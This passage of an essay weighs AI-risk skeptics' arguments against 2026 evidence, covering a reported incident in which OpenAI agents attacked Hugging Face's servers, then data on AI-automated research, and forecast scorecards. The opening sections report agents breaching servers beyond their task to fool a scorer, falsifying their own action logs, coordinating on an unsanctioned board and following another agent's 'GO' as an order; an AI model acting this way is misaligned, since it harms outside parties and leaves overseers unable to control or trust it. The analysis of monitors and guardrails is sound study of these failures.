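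OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI, together with Ryan Greenblatt, who had raised GPT-4o's score on ARC in 2024. They found that about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents gained control of some of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data before it locked them out on 13 July.

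According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped its systems would reveal how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had already worked out the answers, called flags, by cheating. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check whether they had used the specified weakness. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

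An AI system sorted the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
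| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check the sorting in detail. By the same method, about 60% of the agents were mainly concerned with the scorer, and about 30% with solutions or earlier attempts. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, also concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

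Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. But of 533 agents that had been using the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. METR searched its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

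The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. Their written reasoning was about fooling the scorer and rarely about hiding from people. METR warned that it might have missed more sophisticated tampering, and that the volume of data had forced it to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. It also said it had not examined whether the agents it studied would have done worse things in other circumstances.

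### Whether training strengthened the habit

OpenAI's account explains how the agents may have learned to behave this way. In reinforcement learning, a training program rewards a model's successful attempts, which makes similar attempts more likely. If the program checks only the result, it also rewards any cheating that produces the right result.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the internal model. As training went on, the model more often searched for hidden files or the test's own code and probed the limits of its tools. Severe cases of unauthorised messages between agents also became more frequent. OpenAI believes the messaging grew out of tasks on which it had trained agents to work together. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were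 among them. The agents had learned to keep trying, and the test did not reward them for reporting that a task was impossible.

This is some evidence that reinforcement learning makes models pursue intermediate goals such as access and information. But it comes from one company's analysis of one run, with no comparison model that had the same training without rewards for cheating, and OpenAI wrote only that the rewards "may have contributed". If OpenAI is right, this weakens Pinker's inference that AI systems will lack unwanted motives because natural selection did not shape them. Reinforcement learning does not select for defeating rivals or having offspring, which is a reason to expect no lust for power, but like natural selection it selects behaviour by its results, and it can produce habits that no engineer chose.

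### Which explanation fits

The evidence counts heavily against a drive to dominate. Agents at OpenAI repeatedly gave up their own chance of success so that others could learn. One agreed to an experiment that its coordinator described as "permadeath", after reasoning that it had little left to gain for itself. Even the agent that came closest to ruling the others on the board, handing out hundreds of assignments, seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection with its test. METR acknowledged that the agent's run may just have ended. An agent that valued power for its own sake would not have lost interest in controlling a company's servers because they were unrelated to its test.

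Pursuit of a task with poorly set limits explains more of what happened. The agents were trying to pass a test, treated its rules as obstacles, and kept going when they could not pass honestly. This explanation also fits the shutdown experiments, in which clear priorities removed the resistance.

Instrumental convergence explains which steps the agents took. Two thirds of the agents in METR's sample sought access or credentials that many agents could use, and OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering whatever might help the group. By 19 July agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The sacrifices also fit this explanation, because under instrumental convergence survival is useful only as a means to a goal, and it is of little use to an agent that thinks it has already failed. Like Stuart Russell's coffee robot,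 an agent can acquire power simply because it is trying to finish a job.

Pinker and LeCun were therefore right that intelligence does not bring a wish for power. They also claimed that a machine will not seek power unless somebody designs it to, which now looks wrong if seeking power as a means to another goal counts. Nobody designed OpenAI's agents to take over another company's servers. The incident was still far from a takeover, since Hugging Face locked the agents out and OpenAI stopped the remaining runs within days.

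Their reliance on competent engineers fared worse. LeCun had written in 2019 that nobody would be stupid enough to build a car without brakes. OpenAI had a monitoring system that reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these evaluations. OpenAI estimated that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had also observed agents using a message board in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident in July did not know how much this mattered. The monitor's performance afterwards, however, supports LeCun's view that one AI system can help to catch another.

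### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun's remedy is to build a different kind of machine. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI systems something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of the "objective-driven AI" he had long proposed, in which machines could act only to complete objectives that people gave them, subject to guardrails built into their design. He said the two most important guardrails were submission to humans and empathy, alongside many simpler ones such as not running people over, and he compared the guardrails to animal instincts.

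The proposal adds guardrails to the planning machine he described in 2022, which picks the actions *a* whose predicted states *s* have the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i G_i(s_t)$$

*C* measures how far the final state is from completing the task, and each *G* is a guardrail, a fixed penalty function whose value rises when a state is dangerous. The guardrails apply at every step, so if the penalties are high enough, the machine gains nothing from a good result that it can reach only by doing something forbidden. A language model has no such separate term. Training makes some answers less likely, but a persuasive message can make them more likely again.

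The Hugging Face transcripts give this idea some support. One agent had noted that its instructions did not cover harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if somebody had authorised it. A fixed penalty for entering systems outside the task would not have weakened under a deadline. LeCun had also argued that an agent must be able to predict the consequences of its actions to be safe. Many of these agents did predict them, at least in words, but went ahead because they lacked a strong enough reason to stop.

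Russell's objection from 2019 still applies, since designers have to think of every guardrail in advance. The incident adds the more specific problem that a guardrail relies on the machine's own estimate of the situation, so "submission to humans" protects nobody if the machine mistakes another agent's message for a human order. The agents also worked hard to change what they thought the scorer would see. A planner that minimises a guardrail's score would likewise benefit from any state the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. LeCun could answer that fixed guardrails are easier to test than a language model's habits, which is plausible, but he has no working human-level system to show it with.

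Ordinary safeguards already help a good deal. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. Whether that is enough depends on the number of agents. Suppose that OpenAI starts 20,000 agents and that, without safeguards, one in 100 would break out. A hundredfold improvement cuts the expected number from 200 to 2, and the chance that at least one breaks out is:

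$$1-(1-0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%$$

In July, one agent's request for help was enough to start the main message board. Yoshua Bengio suggested in 2019 that a 99.9% chance of success might satisfy LeCun but not Russell. With large numbers of agents, that difference matters sooner than either man had reason to expect.

### How the other skeptics' arguments fare

Pinker, Mitchell, Gary Marcus and François Chollet do not seem to have published detailed responses to the Hugging Face reports, but their earlier arguments apply to the events described. In 2023 Pinker called a machine that sacrifices every other goal to one "artificially stupid". That describes agents that attacked a company for no gain in their scores, but they were also skilled enough to get in, so being stupid in this sense did little to make them safe. Pinker had also complained that nobody can see how a neural network reaches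 its goal. OpenAI's monitors partly address this, because the agents wrote their plans in words that another program could read, though METR noted that such reasoning may not reveal everything.

Mitchell had argued in 2019 that common sense and social judgment would restrain a generally intelligent machine. The agents had enough social judgment to recognise an unethical act but usually committed it anyway. She could reasonably reply that they were not generally intelligent, but they did not fail for lack of understanding.

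Marcus's 2023 concern that companies were building systems they could not control well comes closest to what happened. But he expected the trouble to come from mediocre systems that people trusted too much, while these agents were very capable at what they did wrong.

Chollet's comparison with a route-finding program also needs a qualification. Like such a program, OpenAI's agents did not choose their goal, but the means of reaching a goal can intrude on other people's property. ExploitGym's instructions specified the permitted method and warned that using any other would count as a failure, and the agents spent days trying to make it look as if they had used the permitted one.

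## 2025 to 2026: AI systems doing AI research and the denial of an intelligence explosion

OpenAI uses agents for much of its AI research, which is a step towards recursive self-improvement. François Chollet argued in 2017 that bottlenecks would hold any such process to steady progress, but he had no data on how much AI would help with research. By late 2026, companies and outside researchers had published some data on this.

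### How a bottleneck limits the speed-up

If AI made 80% of research work ten times faster and left the other 20% unchanged, a project that used to take 100 days would take 8 + 20 = 28 days, so research would go about 3.6 times faster. The unchanged work would grow from 20% of the project's time to 71%. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would still take 20 days.

| Share of work unchanged | Speed-up if the rest goes ten times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
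|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 0% | 10 | No limit |

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and the same arithmetic limited Scott Aaronson's sped-up Einstein. Halving the unchanged share doubles the limit in the last column, so a model that learns to do one of the remaining tasks can matter more than one that gets even faster at coding. The strength of Chollet's argument depends on whether some share of the work stays out of reach or that share keeps shrinking.

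According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's model Claude now writes so much of the company's code that human review has become the bottleneck. Chollet had predicted this kind of bottleneck. Anthropic could let models review the code too, if it trusted them to.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

Anthropic says that the share of its research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure as a sign of rapid automation. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the 26% may consist mostly of the easier tasks. Even if Claude did that 26% instantly, research would go only 1.35 times faster unless AI also helped people with the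 rest.

On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This ratio is a poor measure of progress because an agent can spend hours on something useless.

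OpenAI's figures on steering are more informative. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was also a tiny part of what the agents wrote. This fits Yann LeCun's remark in January 2026 that planning at several levels was an unsolved problem, but a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out, and researchers may prefer to do their own planning. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, but it still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

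### An outside test of research ability

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the main research question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers anywhere. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded their work. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

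Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may undervalue a different approach to it. Still, the result suggests which work belongs in the unchanged share. Deciding what to study also resembles one of the warning signs Oren Etzioni called canaries, a machine that formulates its own learning problems.

Chan and colleagues cite evidence on the other side. AI systems have beaten human experts on one AI safety research problem, and in some situations they are better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. An automated system has also written a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues distrust peer review as evidence because overworked reviewers give inconsistent verdicts.

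### METR's inspection of Anthropic

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. In a private version, it put the speed-up at just under two times but allowed that it might already be more than double. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

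METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

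If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and by itself would have made progress about 1.7 times faster. By Amdahl's law, making a little under half of the work ten times faster would produce the same speedup. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave a far higher figure, estimating that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

The difference between 12 and 1.7 seems to illustrate Chollet's point well, since faster individuals still have to wait for experiments, reviews and one another. But bottlenecks explain less of the difference if employees overestimated their own speed. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and in May it had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing (METR, 2026).

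METR's own estimate is also uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

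Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. He also asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, which is a fair question because METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant.

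Progress looks steadier in the public record. In September the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That index covers released models from all companies, while METR included Anthropic's unreleased ones. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes clear only when one counts the unreleased models. Both findings can be true, and part of Anthropic's gain may come from catching up with its rivals. Chollet's description of progress as steady therefore still fits the industry as outsiders see it, but it may no longer fit Anthropic.

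### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A company that doubles its pace once and then keeps to the new pace has not had an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Their condition is a product of three quantities:

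$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

- *g*<sub>A</sub>/*g*<sub>R</sub> is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer needs less computing power to train an equally capable model.
- *ε*<sub>R,C</sub> is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%.
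- *ε*<sub>C,A</sub> is the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

They calculated that the condition holds if each extra point on Epoch's index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

These two figures are rough estimates of the quantities missing from the 2017 dispute. Each further point is 15% harder to gain than the last (*k* in the earlier formula) and adds 9% to research effort (*m*). With staff and computing power fixed, ten more points would cut the pace of progress to about (1.09/1.15)¹⁰, or 59% of its starting level. If each point raised productivity by 20% instead, ten points would make progress about one and a half times as fast. Actual progress has not slowed, because companies keep adding researchers and chips.

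This is the best numerical support for Chollet's conclusion, but it is a rough estimate based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. Cunningham and colleagues, who published in September, before METR's report, also found that the gain had been rising. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, estimated that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

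*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-improvement with a number like an epidemic's reproduction number. It is above 1 when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. In the paper's model, the number can pass 1 before anyone notices faster progress, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1. Epoch's steady line and Anthropic's doubled pace therefore don't prove whether the self-improvement loop is weak or strong.

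### What full automation would change

Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published their paper on 28 September. They agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but they think AI could do most AI research within a few years and possibly all of it.

Once AI does all the research, software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress then accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If *r* is 0.5, doubling the effort makes software only 1.4 times as efficient, which adds too few researchers to keep up the pace. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the effort makes software 2.3 times as efficient, so the number of researchers more than doubles and progress accelerates.

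Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. This directly challenges Chollet's argument from the history of science, in which diminishing returns kept progress linear. But the estimates are based on limited data from years when people did the research.

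The calculation also leaves out bottlenecks that AI researchers would face even if they did all the work:

- **Experiments need computing power.** If experiments have to grow as fast as the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot cause an explosion. Nobody knows whether they do.
- **Training takes time.** A large training run can last three months or more. Improving an existing model may avoid some of the wait, but nobody knows how much.
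- **Some fields give slow feedback.** An AI can quickly test a change to a program, while a biologist has to wait for cells, as Kevin Kelly argued in 2017.

Cunningham and colleagues add that a spurt can end because only some parts of the software have room to improve. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at AI research but not much better at work whose results are hard to check. That would be a kind of explosion, but it would not produce a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

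### What would count against the skeptics

Chollet also argued that self-improving systems provoke opposition from outside. OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack is consistent with this argument. But when OpenAI limited work on its Astra model in August, researchers offset most of the effect by moving to other models. In the week after the restriction, the computing power that OpenAI's reinforcement-learning teams gave to models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but the move to other models made up for about 85% of that drop.

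The skeptics themselves have said little about this subject recently. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that LeCun did not co-author the September paper, but his absence is weak evidence of his opinion. ARC Prize's interest in testing recursive self-improvement suggests that Chollet and his colleagues consider it real enough to measure.

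The 2026 evidence supports Chollet's claim that when one part of research speeds up, another part becomes the bottleneck, but it does not yet support his inference that progress must therefore stay steady. If METR is right, progress at one company has already stopped being steady. No company has reached the point where AI does nearly all the research, so nobody can test what happens then.

The clearest evidence against Chollet would be a company whose progress kept accelerating through several generations of models while its staff and computing power stayed the same. No company is likely to run that experiment, so the next best approach is to estimate how much of the progress comes from added staff and computing power and see whether the rest is accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would need for this, including how quickly algorithms improve inside the companies and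 how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on the last of these.

METR, which had a better view than most, saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in that conclusion and changed its understanding of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part of the report that bears most directly on Chollet's argument. McCandlish has promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

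## 2020 to 2026: the warning signs skeptics proposed and whether they appeared

No experiment can yet settle whether AI will keep speeding up its own development, so the next best evidence is warning signs that people named in advance. Oren Etzioni published four in February 2020, in an MIT Technology Review article called *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*. Rodney Brooks had published dated predictions in 2018, and Gary Marcus began offering bets on his own predictions in 2022. All three lists are specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

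### Etzioni's four canaries

Etzioni used the word "canary" for an achievement that would warn that human-level AI was near, as canaries once warned coal miners of bad air. That October, he told Stanford HAI that he was tired of speculation about when AGI would arrive. He would say that it was a long way off, others would answer that it could come in five years, and nobody could prove a negative.

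He offered the four canaries as examples and did not claim the list was complete. In the October interview he also said he would start a Turing test by giving the machine the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In a Turing test, a person converses with a machine and tries to tell it from a human. The table quotes his conditions and gives a ruling on each as of late 2026.

| Sign | Etzioni's condition | Ruling |
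|---|---|---|
| Machines that frame their own learning problems | "The automatic formulation of learning problems" | Partly triggered |
| Self-driving cars | "only when human-level driving is achieved" | Partly triggered |
| AI doctors | A doctor's abilities "across a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances" | Partly triggered |
| Limited Turing tests | "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic" | Triggered |
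| The SAT (October 2020) | "The full SAT, including the essay questions" | Triggered, with some doubt about the essays |

Etzioni left out victories at Go, poker and video games because he thought people did most of the work in them. Engineers framed the problem and designed the solution, which the machine then ran. He compared saying that machines learn to saying that baby penguins fish, when their parents catch the fish and feed it to them. His first canary was therefore a machine that sets its own learning problems. He also left out the full Turing test, because a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence and the warning would come too late.

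He said that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design reliable off-switches and decide what AI must never do. Until then, he thought, talk of catastrophe distracted people from real problems, such as AI's effects on jobs and on the fairness of criminal sentencing.

### How the canaries fared

Agents can now choose the data and methods for a research question that people give them, but people still choose most of the questions.

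Driverless taxis have become an ordinary service in parts of several American cities. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Waymo, Google's sister company, was operating in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta at the end of 2025 and planned to add five more cities in 2026. An August 2025 estimate put its fleet at about 1,800 cars. Amazon's Zoox gave free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla's taxis in Austin carried paying customers with an employee in the front passenger seat.

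Waymo's safety record is good. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and reported 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo did this analysis itself and chooses where its cars drive, but the difference is large.

However, Etzioni had written that people should deploy limited self-driving cars as soon as they reduce accidents, but that only human-level driving would count as a warning sign. Waymo's cars still need human help. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that stationary Waymos blocked intersections. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. The companies don't publish how often remote staff intervene, but Brooks writes that it is believed to happen every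 few miles.

A Waymo tried to squeeze past a delivery truck outside Brooks's house, where a long load stuck out past the truck's side. Brooks walked at the car to make it back up, and it tried twice more. He thought any human driver would have understood the situation and turned around. Brooks reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. It also does not yet serve any city with regular heavy snow. Etzioni didn't say whether human-level driving must cover all roads and weather, or whether a car may ask a person what to do.

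The best evidence on AI doctors is a trial Google published in 2025 of AMIE, a language model adapted for medical conversations. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and discussed each one twice by text message, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and the specialists who graded the conversations rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The format favoured AMIE because doctors rarely work by text message, and the trial included no real patients.

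An Oxford team led by Andrew Bean gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what to do. On their own, the language models tested named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. The models were a generation older than today's, but the study shows that medical knowledge is only part of a doctor's job. A doctor also has to draw out what the patient forgets to mention and make sure the patient understands the advice.

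AI has had some success as an adviser in clinics. In a study of nearly 40,000 visits to Kenyan clinics, clinicians whose work an OpenAI model checked made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. Etzioni's AI doctor would do much more, including interviewing patients, considering complications, consulting colleagues and coping with the unexpected. No trial has tested a machine on all of these tasks with real patients over months. Etzioni asked only that the AI "approximate" a doctor's abilities, and never said whether one that cannot examine a patient would count.

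For the fourth canary, Etzioni told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa replied, "I don't know that one." A useful answer requires working out that "it" means the trophy. The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed sentences like this, called Winograd schemas, as a test of common sense.

Even in 2020, Alexa was not representative of what AI could do. A reader commenting on *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* pointed out that GPT-2 had already raised the best language-model score on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. Marcus, Ernest Davis and others later wrote that models with extra training on such problems had passed 90% by 2019. By then, Etzioni's institute had built a larger and harder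 set, WinoGrande. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on it in 2023, compared with 94% for people.

ChatGPT made long conversations with a computer about almost any subject routine in late 2022. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran a controlled Turing test. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of human character, more often than they picked the real person, and about a third of the time without those instructions. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

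Etzioni's fourth warning sign has therefore appeared. He could argue about the word "substantive", but most people who have discussed history or physics with a current model would not. It is harder to say whether models have passed the full Turing test, which in his article meant that human-level AI had arrived. In his October interview, he had already agreed with his interviewer, John Etchemendy, that the usual test measures how easy people are to fool. He said a true test would have to be careful, methodical and comprehensive, which a five-minute chat is not.

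Etchemendy called the version that begins with the SAT "the Etzioni test". In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 in mathematics. The essay is harder to check, because the SAT's organisers dropped it for most students in 2021. On the essays in the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools, GPT-4 scored 4 out of 6, which was about average. Etzioni also wanted the machine to make the same mistakes as people, and no model does. For example, GPT-4 could miscount the words in the question it was answering. But the exam was only his first step, and he never published a list of the others.

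### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to grade them every January until 2050, when he will be 95. He predicted that most of the developments would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, some "by" a certain year, and a few not in his lifetime, by which he means before 2050.

In January 2026 he concluded that the predictions had held up pretty well and that he had been a little too optimistic. That is a fair assessment of his robot predictions. He had said that no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, before 2028. By mid-2026 he had not seen a reliable demonstration of even one of these tasks, so he marked the prediction correct 18 months early. He did the same with his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of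 the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo expected to be in ten by the end of 2026. If that number doubled every year, it would reach 40 at the end of 2028 and pass 50 in 2029.

Brooks graded two of his other predictions generously. He had predicted that no driverless taxi would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major city before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but he did not mark himself wrong, because remote staff help the cars. He calls such cases "hemming and hawing". The cars' reliance on remote staff matters to engineers and for judging Etzioni's second canary, but a taxi driver who relied on Brooks's date would have faced competition much sooner than he expected.

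Brooks also graded himself generously on language models. In 2018 he predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would come to agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning. He counts large language models as that thing, while admitting that he did not foresee what it would be and was lucky with the date. He was right that something big would come, but language models are deep learning, as he explains in the same scorecard, where he describes them as many more layers of the same kind of network.

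Brooks also benefits from the form of his predictions. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the thing arrives early, so anyone who picks late enough dates will do well. Predictions with a final date are a stricter test, and he has missed some of those by being too hopeful. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies that offer them is still building its new vehicles, and the other has paused its programme for two years.

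The predictions closest to AGI are still open. Brooks says there will be no AI with a continuous existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and no robot in his lifetime that understands its own existence as a six-year-old does. These could serve as warning signs for his own view that AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2200. If a doglike robot appeared in 2032, for example, he would have a strong reason to move that date earlier.

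In 2025 he also predicted that the next ten years of work on language models would go largely into mechanisms that keep them "boxed in". The Hugging Face attack gives this some support, since OpenAI had such a mechanism but had not switched it on.

### Marcus's lists and bets

In 2022 Elon Musk told Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would probably exist by 2029. Marcus responded with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI*, in which he called Musk's record of predicting dates "spotty". He also offered to bet $100,000 on five things AI would still be unable to do in 2029, which The Next Web (2022) reports he ranked from the easiest for most people to the hardest. The first was watching a film and explaining accurately who the characters are and what they want. The others were understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar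 kitchen, writing long programs without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if machines could do three of the five.

Musk had not replied when Marcus wrote the letter. Within days the stake rose to $500,000, which Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. When Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, Marcus raised the offer to $10 million in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*. Marcus would probably have won. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts, judged a similar prediction by Musk "mostly false", though it noted that such claims are hard to grade because AI's abilities are uneven.

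Miles Brundage did accept a bet, in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, reused four of the five tasks from 2022, dropped the kitchen because neither man wanted the bet to depend on robots, and added six more. These included writing obituaries to the standard of the *New York Times* and mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours. They also set terms that the earlier list had lacked:

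- A panel of judges, chosen by agreement, decides, and may take months to do so.
- Each task may use about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.
- Some tailoring to a task is fine, but ten completely separate systems would not count.
- For the proofs, the AI must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

Brundage pays $20,000 if he loses, and Marcus pays $2,000 if he loses. Odds of 10 to 1 normally make sense only for somebody at least 91% sure of winning, since 20,000 / 22,000 is about 0.91. But both men promised to donate their money whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The odds are therefore weak evidence of how sure Brundage was.

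Forecasters' probabilities make the difference between the two lists clearer. The probabilities in the table come from an early 2025 copy of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus.

| | Offer to Musk, 2022 | Bet with Brundage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2029 | End of 2027 |
| Tasks | 5 | 10 |
| Successes that would beat Marcus | 3 | 8 |
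| Forecasters' probability that he would lose | 96% | 17% |

Forecasters on the same site expected Marcus to lose on his 2022 terms and win on his 2024 terms, partly because of the two extra years and partly because the newer list includes prize-level books, screenplays and discoveries. This supports the complaint that skeptics raise their demands as machines improve. In Marcus's defence, both lists came with a fixed deadline, and Brundage agreed to the second.

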